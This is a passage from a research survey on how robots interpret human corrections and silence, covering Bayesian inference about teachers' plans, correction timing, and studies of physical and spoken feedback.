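which is a probability of about 0.97. The correction alone gave 0.95. Narration therefore adds little about this particular order, but it gives the robot a list of the steps and names for the objects, neither of which the correction supplies in full.

Neither remark gives the teacher's reason. The robot could ask up to two questions based on the changed scenes in the earlier test for revealed intent. It first asks whether the order would still matter with a roomy box. If so, the teacher wants the pen on top. If not, the robot asks whether the order would matter if someone held the bag open. If it would, the reason is that the sponge won't fit past the pen. Otherwise, the sponge was there to prop the bag open. This works only if the true reason is one of these three, so an open question ("Why the sponge first?") may be better when the robot has no good list of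 candidates.

Some teachers already mix these methods. One of Ramaraj and colleagues' participants narrated how to build a wall, then removed a block and asked the robot to finish it. Later, the same teacher asked for a red wall before explaining what one was, and gave an example when the robot could not build it. Another participant worked in the opposite order, starting with colours and shapes and moving on to walls. A robot that required a full narration before acting would suit the first teacher better than the second.

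Some systems also combine the signals. The robot built by Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues uses narration to find the actions and asks questions to group them. *Apprentice Tutor Builder* (2024) describes a software agent that learns to solve problems from a teacher's demonstrations. It asks the teacher to label each demonstrated step, then attempts the next step itself and asks whether it was correct. If the teacher says no, it tries something else, and when it has nothing left to try, it requests another demonstration. The labels name the parts of the task, and the attempts show which parts the agent has learned incorrectly.

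None of this work measured whether combining narration and correction recovers the teacher's plan better than either alone. Wang and Rambow's experiments come closest, although they concern pictures. Follow-up questions could help when they refined or repaired an initial description. The models did worst when they received no description and had to identify the picture through yes-or-no questions alone, even though they asked the most questions in that condition. This is a reason to start with some narration instead of relying on the robot to find out everything later.

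The models were also often overconfident. A robot with the same fault that asks only when it is unsure would ask too rarely, and its teacher would discover many of its misunderstandings by watching it make mistakes.

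## Does a correction describe the teacher's plan or the robot's weakness?

Suppose the packing robot reaches for the sponge but brings its gripper down two centimetres too far to the right. The teacher says "move a bit to the left", the robot shifts, and the grasp succeeds. The session log now contains "pick up the sponge", "move a bit to the left" and "put the sponge in the bag". The first and last instructions belong to the teacher's plan, but the middle one was needed only because the robot's camera is slightly misaligned. If the robot learns the move to the left as a step, it will miss the sponge once an engineer realigns the camera.

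Shi and colleagues stored such corrections in the same format as ordinary steps. That helped their robot pack bags, but it makes the robot's instructions a poor guide to the teacher's subgoals. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) similarly argue in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* that the behaviour produced by a physical correction may only be an acceptable way out of the state the robot had got into, not what the person would have chosen from the start.

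### A third explanation for "the sponge first"

A correction about the task can also reflect a weakness of the robot. The earlier calculation for "no, the sponge first" considered plan A, which requires the sponge to go in first, and plan B, which has no required order. Under plan C, the teacher also has no preferred order, but knows that this robot drops pens into a closed bag and that a sponge would prop the bag open. The numbers in this table are again illustrative.

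| Plan | Probability beforehand | Chance of saying "no, the sponge first" | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the sponge must go in first | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 / 0.352 ≈ 0.68 |
| B: no preferred order | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.012 / 0.352 ≈ 0.03 |
| C: no preferred order, but this robot drops pens | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 / 0.352 ≈ 0.28 |

The correction still makes plan B very unlikely. But the probability of A is now only 0.68, compared with 0.95 when there were two plans, and C has nearly all the rest. The correction barely helps the robot tell A from C, because both kinds of teacher say it about equally often. A was twice as likely as C before the teacher spoke, and is 2.4 times as likely afterwards. The probability the robot gives C should therefore depend mostly on what it already knew, such as how many pens it has dropped in front of this teacher.

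With this robot and this bag, plans A and C call for the same behaviour. If someone fits a better gripper, a teacher with plan A will still want the sponge in first, while a teacher with plan C will accept either order.

Some models of physical corrections do represent what the person thinks of the robot. *MILE* (2025) separates the behaviour a person prefers from their mental model of the robot. In the version that Wang and Fitzgerald adapted for comparison with their own method, the probability that a person steps in is

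P(step in) = Φ((V_h − V_r − c) / σ),

where V_h is the value of what the person prefers, V_r is the value they expect from the robot, c is a threshold, σ is the amount of noise, and Φ turns the result into a probability. So a person may step in because they want something different, or because they expect little of the robot. Once they have taken over, however, the model treats their movements as evidence about V_h alone. A teacher with plan C breaks that assumption, because they choose the correction itself to suit the robot's limits. *MILE* also assumes that people have an accurate picture of the robot, and lists corrections in language as future work.

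### Which failures one sentence can fix

Kwon and colleagues provide the best evidence on what small motion corrections are about. They ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks that neither had trained on, with 74 distinct instructions among them. OpenVLA-OFT failed at least once on 73 of these instructions and π0.5 on 60, giving 133 model-instruction pairs. One annotator sorted the pairs into four kinds of failure.

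| Failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Told to take the middle bowl of a row, it takes the bowl in the middle of the camera image | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Told to fetch the milk, it takes a can | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | It reaches the right object but grasps too high or pushes too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | It completes the first subgoal and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

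Only in execution misalignment does the robot have the right target and the right plan. The researchers' system, CorrectVLA, aims at these failures and leaves the policy itself unchanged:

1. A person watches a failed attempt once and writes a sentence, such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds".
2. A language model, GPT-5 mini, turns each clause into a direction, a size and a time window. "Slightly" means 0.3 to 0.5 of the largest step the robot's controller allows, "more" means 0.5 to 0.8, and "much" means 0.8 to 1.
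3. During the window, the system adds a push to the policy's own movement. The push is w · φ(t), where w is the signed size and φ(t) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0.
4. When the window closes, the policy finishes the task by itself. The system reuses the same push on later attempts.

If the model chooses w = −0.6 for the sentence above, the push peaks at 60% of the largest downward step. The windows can be very short. In one simulated task, π0.5 had to put a black bowl in the top drawer but kept getting stuck at the drawer. A corrective downward push in the first half-second fixed this.

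The researchers wrote corrections only for tasks with execution misalignment, and tested them on π0.5. On tasks the model had trained on, the corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures, raising success from 93.1% to 96.3%. On unfamiliar tasks, they recovered 33 of 328 failures, raising success from 27.1% to 34.4%. Only 64 of those 328 failures came from execution misalignment, the kind a correction could fix, so the corrections recovered about half of the failures they could have helped with, even though only four of the 13 relevant instructions had a correction. They worked best where the robot failed in the same way every time. For the bowl and the drawer, they recovered nine failures out of ten.

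Some of these recoveries may be luck, since the researchers did not test whether the robot would succeed by trying again without a correction. In Park and colleagues' experiment, a new random seed alone turned about a fifth of failures into successes. GPT-5 mini's results suggest that luck played a smaller part here. The model watched the same videos, wrote corrections in the same format, and recovered nothing in up to ten attempts. If retrying often worked on these tasks, some of those attempts should have succeeded, unless the model's corrections made things worse.

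The tests on a real arm give clearer evidence because the researchers applied the correction on every trial. The arm had succeeded in 95% of pick-and-place trials in the workspace where π0.5 was trained. The researchers then moved the robot's base.

| Task after the move | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, familiar object (each of two conditions) | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
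| Pick and place, new object | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Folding a shirt | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Stacking boxes | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Each set of 30 trials had three runs of ten. For pick and place, one sentence was enough for each failing run and took 40 to 80 seconds to write. The robot completed at most one step when folding or stacking, so those failures were in planning.

The study has limits as evidence about spoken corrections. The annotator who labelled the failures also chose which tasks would get a correction, and the researchers wrote all the corrections. They knew what kind of sentence the system could use, which an ordinary teacher may not know. They also wrote each correction after the failure, with a video to consult, so they could specify that the trouble lay between 2.6 and 2.8 seconds, which a teacher standing beside the robot cannot easily do.

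### What such a correction leaves out

A small motion correction fixes a failure only when the robot already had the right target and plan, so these corrections carry the least information about subgoals. At most, they confirm the current subgoal. If the robot is reaching for a sponge and the teacher says only that the gripper should be further left, the sponge is probably the right target.

The person instead contributes knowledge of the robot. Kwon and colleagues suggest that people succeeded where GPT-5 mini failed because they could judge when the miss happened and how large it was in terms of the robot's own movements. Both judgements are about the robot rather than the bowls or drawers. The researchers doubt that a stronger model alone would close the gap, since GPT-6 Astra still misjudges lift heights and approach angles when it controls a robot, even where it seems to have understood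 the task.

Sorting corrections into motion and task doesn't reliably separate those about the robot from those about the plan, because a task correction can also reflect the robot's weakness. In this benchmark, the instruction already named the goal. If the robot takes a can and the person says "the milk, not the can", they are repeating themselves to a robot that can't tell the two apart. "The middle of the row, not the middle of your picture" is more informative because it shows what the speaker meant by "middle", but it still adds no step to the plan.

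A motion correction can express a preference. "Slower" may mean that the robot is about to miss, or that the teacher dislikes it throwing things. The taxonomy covers only failed tasks, so it leaves out cases where the robot finishes the job in a way the teacher hates. The percentages also count failed instructions rather than remarks, and people may comment on some kinds of failure far more often than others.

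### People adjust their words to the robot

A teacher's choice of words also depends on what they believe the robot can understand. In *From Communicative Strategies to Cognitive Modelling*, Fischer and Moratz had 15 people type instructions to a small wheeled robot. An experimenter pointed at an object, and the participant had to get the robot to drive to it. The robot understood only descriptions of the goal, such as "drive up to the right cube". If it could not process an instruction, the screen displayed "error" and the participant tried again.

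About half the participants, mostly computer scientists, started by naming the goal. The others started with a path, such as driving one metre ahead. When an instruction failed, nearly everyone tried a more basic one, going from goals to paths, then to bare movements like "turn!", and sometimes to the robot's parts. One person first told the robot to go ahead and to the right, then to turn 45 degrees, then to drive ten centimetres, and finally said "engine on".

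The experimenter chose the goal object, and it stayed the same throughout. A learner that took the wording literally would have recorded a plan with the engine as its first step. The participant's opinion of the robot changed between instructions, and that opinion was wrong, because the simpler instructions were the ones the robot could not understand. Fischer and Moratz report that people resisted changing course even when the experimenter hinted that they should. The participants were retyping instructions after an error message, not commenting on a movement, and people who are used to talking to language models might be readier to name a goal. But a teacher who wants the sponge may still say "left, left, stop" to a robot that has just failed three times.

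In a more recent study, *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people struggled to tell which part of a system had gone wrong. The 35 participants planned kitchen tasks for a two-armed robot. They typed a request, a language model turned it into a plan, and they watched the plan in simulation. In the full version of the system, they could then reword the request or edit the plan directly, including the numbers that set where an object should go. Some people who had trouble placing objects kept rewording the request when changing a number would have been quicker.

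One participant, who had to put a bowl in the centre of the table, told the robot to move it to the middle and then three inches to the left. The second instruction looks like a step in the task, but the bowl had only one destination, so the participant probably added it to make up for a misplaced "middle". A system that learned the task from this request would move the bowl twice on every table. Schroder and colleagues conclude that robots should help people find where a failure arose, as well as giving them ways to fix it.

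### Asking why

The simplest way to tell whether a correction describes the teacher's plan or the robot's weakness is to ask the teacher why they made it. Researchers have tried this in several forms, though apparently not with spoken corrections.

Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, had a robot look for unexplained differences between demonstrations. In one case, a person steering the robot to the bin with a can goes straight over a shirt on the floor but around a drill. GPT-4 lists preferences that would explain the difference, such as avoiding electronics, and gives each a probability. If no preference stands out, the robot asks the person. Twelve people described their preferences in their own words, and simulated robots trained on those answers succeeded more often than robots that relied on GPT-4's best guess.

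But the researchers asked GPT-4 to list only preferences. If the person steered around the drill because this robot trips over hard objects, the list would not include that explanation, and the robot would record that the person dislikes electronics. To cover this case, the list has to include the robot's shortcomings as well.

People struggle to diagnose a robot's failures unaided. In a pilot for *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023), five people watched a simulated arm fail and tried to identify which features of the scene were responsible. None did better than chance. The researchers' software takes a demonstration of the right behaviour and searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot behave that way. If a robot fails to fetch a glass mug, for example, the software might find that the robot would have fetched a ceramic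 one. Twenty people who saw this kind of comparison identified the cause significantly more accurately.

The system then asks the person whether the feature should matter. If they say any mug will do, the robot's trouble with glass is a weakness, but if they wanted a ceramic mug, the material is part of the goal. In tests where the feature mattered to the assigned goal, people said so 79% of the time. This method comes close to separating the teacher's goal from the robot's weakness, although the researchers assigned the goals, generated the demonstrations themselves and worked only in simulation.

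These results suggest asking about the goal rather than the fault. After "no, the sponge first", the packing robot could ask, "Would the order matter if I never dropped anything?" A teacher can answer that without knowing anything about grippers. The robot can also check for some faults itself instead of asking. *Knowing When to Yield* treats the choice between checking the world and asking the speaker as the agent's decision. For instance, if RoboThink's drift check finds a steady pull to the right, that is a good explanation for "a bit to the left".

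Tesla already asks drivers a version of this question. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'* reports that a software update in April 2026 requires drivers who take over from the car to say why. They must choose Preference, Discomfort, Navigation or Critical, or record a voice note, before the question leaves the screen. Several drivers said that the options often don't fit and that they tap one at random to dismiss the question. These drivers take over by hand, but a robot that demanded a reason for every spoken correction would probably get similarly unreliable answers. It would do better to ask rarely, when the answer would change what it does next.

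### Changing the robot and keeping the task

Another approach is to repeat the case with a more capable robot. Suppose the teacher who said "no, the sponge first" now watches a robot that never drops pens, and it too reaches for the pen. A teacher with plan C no longer has a reason to object, so we can give them the same 0.03 chance of doing so as a teacher with plan B. Starting from the probabilities in the first table:

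| With the better robot, the teacher... | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| says "no, the sponge first" again | 0.98 | under 0.01 | 0.02 |
| lets it pass once | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| lets it pass twice | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |

Hearing the correction again nearly settles the question. A single silence is weaker evidence, because in this example even teachers with plan A say nothing two out of five times when the pen goes in first.

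No study seems to have used a better robot to test this. The closest is *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), which varied the robot arm's competence and supplied the block-placing data that Wang and colleagues used to study timing. The arm made both near misses and wrong-colour mistakes, so researchers could use the same design to compare physical corrections of poor movements with those of wrong goals.

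An easier test is to keep the same robot and check whether the correction comes back after the motor error is fixed. *I3L* (2026) gives indirect evidence. Three operators took over a robot arm by remote control when it struggled to hang up a mug, and the researchers retrained it between rounds. Over three rounds, the cumulative share of intervention fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. The robot had clearly improved, but the decline doesn't show whether the operators had been correcting motor errors or expressing preferences. Retraining on corrections can fix a weak grip and teach a preference at the same time, and either would leave people with less to correct. To separate the two, engineers would have to fix the motor error without using the teacher's corrections.

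Kwon and colleagues came close to doing this by accident. Their arm needed no push before they moved its base, and even afterwards it succeeded nine or ten times out of ten when the object was within its training range. The task had not changed, so it was the move that made the corrections necessary. Their microwave correction fits the same pattern, since it spoiled some attempts that needed no help, whereas a real subgoal would have suited those attempts as well as the failures.

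Researchers could run the test deliberately by adding an artificial drift to a robot, as Zhang and colleagues did for RoboThink, and switching it off partway through a teaching session. The teacher should then stop saying "a bit to the left" but keep saying "the sponge first" if that is part of their plan. Researchers would need to let the teacher watch the repaired robot for a while before judging the result. A teacher with plan C speaks up when the robot reaches for the pen, before it drops anything, so they will keep doing so until they notice that it no longer drops pens.

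## When do people correct wrongly, late or not at all?

A teacher who expects the robot to drop the pen may correct it even when the robot was about to pack the pen safely. Most methods for learning from corrections ignore this possibility. They assume that people step in only when the robot is about to make a mistake, that people judge this correctly, and that someone who says nothing approves of what the robot is doing. There is evidence against all three assumptions, though most of it comes from people who pushed or steered a robot rather than talking to it.

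### How the robot's record affects its corrections

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* reports the most direct test. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 trials of placing coloured shapes in matching holes. All the corrections were physical. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact, the arm followed preset paths, and everyone received the full payment.

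Half the participants had a weak robot, which would have succeeded in 25% of trials if left alone, and the rest had a strong one, which would have succeeded in 75%. The researchers also varied the style of motion, with ten people in each combination of robot strength and motion style. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated its direction so that an observer could tell early which hole the arm was heading for. Illegible motion first headed for holes the arm was not going to use.

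The researchers expected people to trust the strong robot, and so to correct it later and miss more of its mistakes. They expected more unnecessary corrections of the weak robot. The paper reports these averages:

| Rate | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| Missed corrections (share of trials heading for failure that the person left alone) | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Unnecessary corrections (share of trials heading for success that the person corrected) | 2.0% | 9.8% |
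| False omissions (share of uncorrected trials that were heading for failure) | 4.1% | 7.1% |

A fourth rate, false corrections, is the share of corrected trials that were heading for success. The paper reports no significant differences in it.

The first two rows appear to contradict the researchers' predictions, because people missed more of the weak robot's mistakes and interfered more with the strong robot's successes. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt.

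However, the first and third rows can't both be right. Each person with the weak robot saw 48 trials heading for failure, so missing 11.3% of them means missing 5.4 on average. Nobody could leave more than 64 trials uncorrected, so the average rate of false omissions must be at least 5.4 / 64, or 8.5%, but the paper gives 4.1%.

The numbers would fit if the paper had swapped the labels of these two rows. Missing 4.1% of 48 failures is about two trials. Participants left nearly 16 successes alone, so about two of the 18 uncorrected trials, or 11%, would have been failures, which matches the first row. If the labels were swapped, people missed 4.1% of the weak robot's mistakes and 7.1% of the strong robot's, as the researchers had predicted. That gap was no longer significant once they excluded the first eight trials. Until someone checks the data, we can't tell from this experiment which robot's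 mistakes people are more likely to miss. The result for unnecessary corrections doesn't depend on these labels.

When the robots' motion was legible or predictable, people also corrected the strong robot earlier than the weak one, again contrary to the prediction. With legible motion, the strong robot had 16% of its path left on average when people corrected it, compared with 4% for the weak robot. The moment of a correction also depends on how well the robot has been doing, which complicates the method described earlier for inferring a goal from that moment. Legible motion had no clear effect on how early people stepped in or how accurately they judged the robot, but the groups were small.

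The researchers also tested the common assumption that people trade precision against effort. Corrections that took more force tended to be more precise, but the correlation was never above 0.18.

Speaking takes less effort than taking hold of the robot's arm, so people could make unnecessary corrections more often by speech than by hand. Nobody seems to have measured this.

### Corrections that make things worse

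A correction can also be bad even when the robot needs help. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, and they could take over with a 3D mouse. To judge the takeovers, the researchers trained a separate policy for each task that could estimate how close any state was to success. By this measure, 30.1% of the takeovers moved the robot away from its goal.

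Some of these were probably clumsy steering, which a spoken correction would avoid. Others may reflect a different plan. A person might want to grasp an object from the left when the researchers' policy would grasp it from the right, so their first movements would look like lost progress.

The study also examined when people take over. The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but its progress over the preceding stretch was worse. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore model the chance of a takeover as

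P(take over) = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise,

where V is the estimated closeness to success, δ is the least progress that the person tolerates, and α and β are the takeover rates when progress has stalled and when it has not. On new data, this model detected 61% of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45% for a model that looked only for bad actions. But only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted actually happened (11% for the other model). The participants' role was to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may have encouraged the pattern.

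If teachers speak up for the same reason, a correction is often about the last several seconds rather than the last movement. This makes it more likely that a teacher who says "no, the sponge first" is responding to the robot's trouble with the pen, as in the earlier example, and not to the order.

### What silence tells the robot

Suppose the robot packs the pen first and the teacher says nothing. In the two-plan example, the teacher would object with probability 0.6 under plan A, which requires the sponge to go in first, and 0.03 under plan B, which has no required order. The probability of silence is therefore 0.4 under A and 0.97 under B. If the plans started out equally likely, the chance of A falls to

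0.4 / (0.4 + 0.97) ≈ 0.29.

So silence is some evidence that the order doesn't matter, but only if the teacher is watching. If w is the probability that they are watching, the probability of silence is 1 − 0.6w under A and 1 − 0.03w under B. The table shows how the chance of A changes when w is one half.

| Is the teacher watching? | Chance of A after one silence | After three silences |
|---|---|---|
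| Always | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Half the time, varying from one packing to the next | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Either throughout or not at all, with equal probability | 0.42 | 0.36 |

In the last row, the second and third silences add little evidence of approval because the teacher may have been out of the room for all three. A robot that counted each silence as a separate approval would become much too confident that the teacher approved.

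Outside the laboratory, people often don't tell a robot about its mistakes. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 customers. People reacted to all but one of its 43 errors, for example by smiling or looking more closely. But they spoke to the robot after only 14% of errors, and phones distracted them in 38% of interactions. They also reacted to some things that weren't errors, such as the robot's deliberately tight grip on the cups.

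If we replace 0.6 with 0.14 in the calculation, silence leaves the chance of A at 0.47, so the robot learns almost nothing from it. Teachers would presumably speak up more often than these customers, who wanted coffee and were dealing with a robot that did not converse.

People may also notice a mistake and choose not to mention it. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) had 28 people build a bench and pack boxes with a robot's help. One participant did not plan to report an error because "I wasn't sure it would be able to fix it", but reported it when the robot asked how things were going. Another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had done something wrong.

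Silence can be a teaching method too. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One robot was cleaning a room and the other was pushing a box of medication across a table. After each video, the participants wrote how they would help the robot learn. From the 204 answers, the researchers developed a framework called TOSS, for the triggers, objectives, signals and strategies of teaching. It includes three kinds of deliberate inaction:

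- withholding, in which the teacher refrains from interfering, for example to encourage independence or test what the robot has learned
- laissez-faire, in which the teacher leaves the robot to explore by itself
- satisfied supervision, in which the teacher thinks the robot has mastered the task

Only the last of these is approval. Laissez-faire can mean that the teacher has run out of ideas, as one participant admitted. But participants could not intervene in the videos, so the study shows only what people say they would do. The published example of withholding is also weak, because it describes leaving the objects where they are rather than holding back a correction.

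Treating silence as approval is risky, though it does not always make learning worse. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) tested this with people who supervised a simulated car and took over when it drove badly. Sometimes they reacted too late, and sometimes they saw a mistake but may have waited to see whether the car would recover. One learning method counted driving as good if no takeover followed within 30 time steps. On a busy highway, the policy it produced crashed or left the road in every test run, compared with 85% of runs for a method that learned only from the person's own driving. At a roundabout and an intersection, the method that relied on silence crashed or left the road slightly less often than the other method.

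### Which moment was the sentence about?

People speak after the event they are responding to, often with a longer delay than the one or two seconds that the retraining systems described earlier allow. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) also uses a delay of about two seconds, based on how quickly its operator took over a robot by hand. Stiber and her colleagues found longer delays in their two studies.

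| What the researchers timed | Average delay after the error |
|---|---|
| An operator taking over the robot | 2 s |
| A spoken report while packing boxes | 6.7 s |
| A spoken report while building a bench | 11.2 s |
| A coffee customer's first reaction of any kind | 18.8 s |

The customers' delays varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds. The bench builders may have been slower than the packers because they had their own work to look at, whereas the packers were idle between instructions. When the robot sometimes asked how the task was going, people reported errors sooner, after 4.0 seconds when packing and 9.8 seconds when building.

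People may notice a mistake long before they mention it. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), people's faces began to react, on average, almost exactly when the error became apparent. Much of the delay before they speak may therefore come from deciding whether to say something and how to phrase it.

Speaking also takes time. Park, Jeong and Gong (2026), in *Premover*, note that giving a robot an instruction can take several seconds, and they let the robot start moving before the person has finished speaking. The robot may then need time to respond. *VITA-E* (2025) reports an average of 2.26 seconds before its robot replied aloud.

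The bag-packing robot in *Yell At Your Robot* chooses a new step every four seconds. If its teacher reacted as slowly as the bench builders, the robot would be two or three steps ahead by the time the teacher spoke. Someone whose only job is to correct the robot would probably react faster.

The simplest way to match a remark to the right moment is to use a fixed window. *Robot Learning on the Job* marks the 15 robot actions before each takeover as suspect. Stiber and colleagues' bench-building robot used a three-second window. When it heard a remark that might be a reaction to an error, it checked whether it had moved in the previous three seconds. If it had, it paused and asked a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" It ignored later remarks unless they clearly reported an error.

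A fixed window fails when delays vary. The TAMER method, described in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), instead spreads each piece of praise or blame over the preceding moments, according to how likely each delay is. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) found that feedback could make learning worse if the learner applied it to the present moment. A learner that allowed for delay succeeded even when its assumptions about the delay were somewhat wrong.

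TAMER deals with feedback that is just good or bad. A spoken correction also has content, which helps to identify the event:

P(event | words, delay) ∝ P(delay) × P(words | event).

Suppose the robot chose the pen eight seconds ago and dropped it two seconds ago, and the probability of a delay is 0.05 for eight seconds and 0.20 for two. A bare "no" fits both events equally well, so the delays alone give an 80% chance that it is about the drop. "No, the sponge first" fits the choice much better. If its probability is 0.6 as a response to the choice and 0.03 as a response to the drop, multiplying by the delay probabilities gives 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030 for the choice and 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.006 for the drop, or an 83% chance that the teacher meant the choice. "A little to the left" could apply to almost any movement, so interpreting motion corrections depends much more on accurate timing.

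The robot can also ask the teacher how late a correction came. After each takeover, Zhu and colleagues had the person rate how late it was on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened or that they could no longer prevent. With a method that used these ratings, 34% of highway runs ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 58% with cruder ratings that nobody had checked against the actual takeovers. A teacher could probably answer a similar question about a spoken correction, such as "Did I go wrong just now, or earlier?"

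### When the teacher misspoke or had a change of mind

Sometimes the robot has done exactly what the teacher said, and it is the instruction that needs correcting. Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022), in *Do this instead*, built a system at Tufts University for such cases. Suppose a person says "Retrieve the block from the Alpha desk" and then, as the robot sets off, "Actually, use the Beta desk." The system works as follows:

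1. It looks for one of 11 cues, such as "actually", "sorry", "no" or "I mean", at the start or end of the sentence. It also checks that the sentence resembles the previous instruction, so that it doesn't mistake "Wait for me to give you the block" for a correction.
2. It stops the robot and searches back through recent steps, latest first, for something that the new words could replace. The Beta desk is a location, so it replaces the Alpha desk and leaves the block alone.
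3. It compares the current state of the world with the new goal. If they conflict, it plans how to remove the conflict.
4. It plans and carries out the corrected instruction.

In one demonstration of the Tufts system, a robot arm had put a soda on a plate for meal number three when the operator asked for meal number one instead. That meal has no soda, so the robot took the soda off before adding the new items. In another, the operator swapped grapes for fries when only peanut butter was on the plate. Both versions of the meal included peanut butter, so there was nothing to undo. RoboThink, by Zhang and colleagues, also undoes work before it carries out a changed request, but it does so by reversing the arm's movements, whereas the Tufts system plans from a description of the scene. Neither system can undo an irreversible action, such as breaking an egg.

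The Tufts system also handles corrections while someone is teaching it a new task. When a teacher said to approach the Beta desk and then "Actually, approach the Alpha desk", the system saved only the second step. Otherwise, it would have learned to visit the wrong desk every time before going to the right one.

Thierauf and colleagues tested whether people interpret such corrections as the system does. They gave 30 people 36 written questions each, such as which block to pass after "Grab the square block" and "Actually, try the arch one." The answers matched the system's in 997 of 1,080 cases (92%). Agreement was only 79% for relative movements such as "Move down" followed by "Move up instead", perhaps because it is unclear whether to undo the first movement. The survey tested only how people interpret sentences, and most of its corrections contained one of the cues. The system will miss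 many corrections without a cue. It also can't infer that changing "hammer" to "screwdriver" means the robot should turn the screw instead of hitting it.

A robot should learn differently from these corrections than from corrections of its own mistakes. The soda was right for meal three, but the operator then asked for a different meal. A robot that treated the soda as a mistake might leave it out the next time someone ordered meal three. The earlier Bayesian calculations would also go wrong here, because they assume the teacher has one plan throughout. After a change of mind there are two plans, and the correction is evidence only about the new one.

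When a teacher corrects a slip of the tongue, the correction shows what they intended all along. But the robot followed the instruction it heard, so its behaviour is not an example of what to avoid. The Tufts system treats slips and changes of mind alike, which is fine for deciding what to do next, since the robot should follow the newer instruction in both cases.

The robot can decide what to learn from a correction by checking whether an earlier instruction already covered the point being corrected. "Pack the bag" doesn't specify an order, so "no, the sponge first" probably corrects the robot's own choice. If the teacher had asked for the pen first and the robot was obeying, "actually, the sponge first" must mean that the teacher misspoke or now wants something else, perhaps because they just saw the robot drop a pen.
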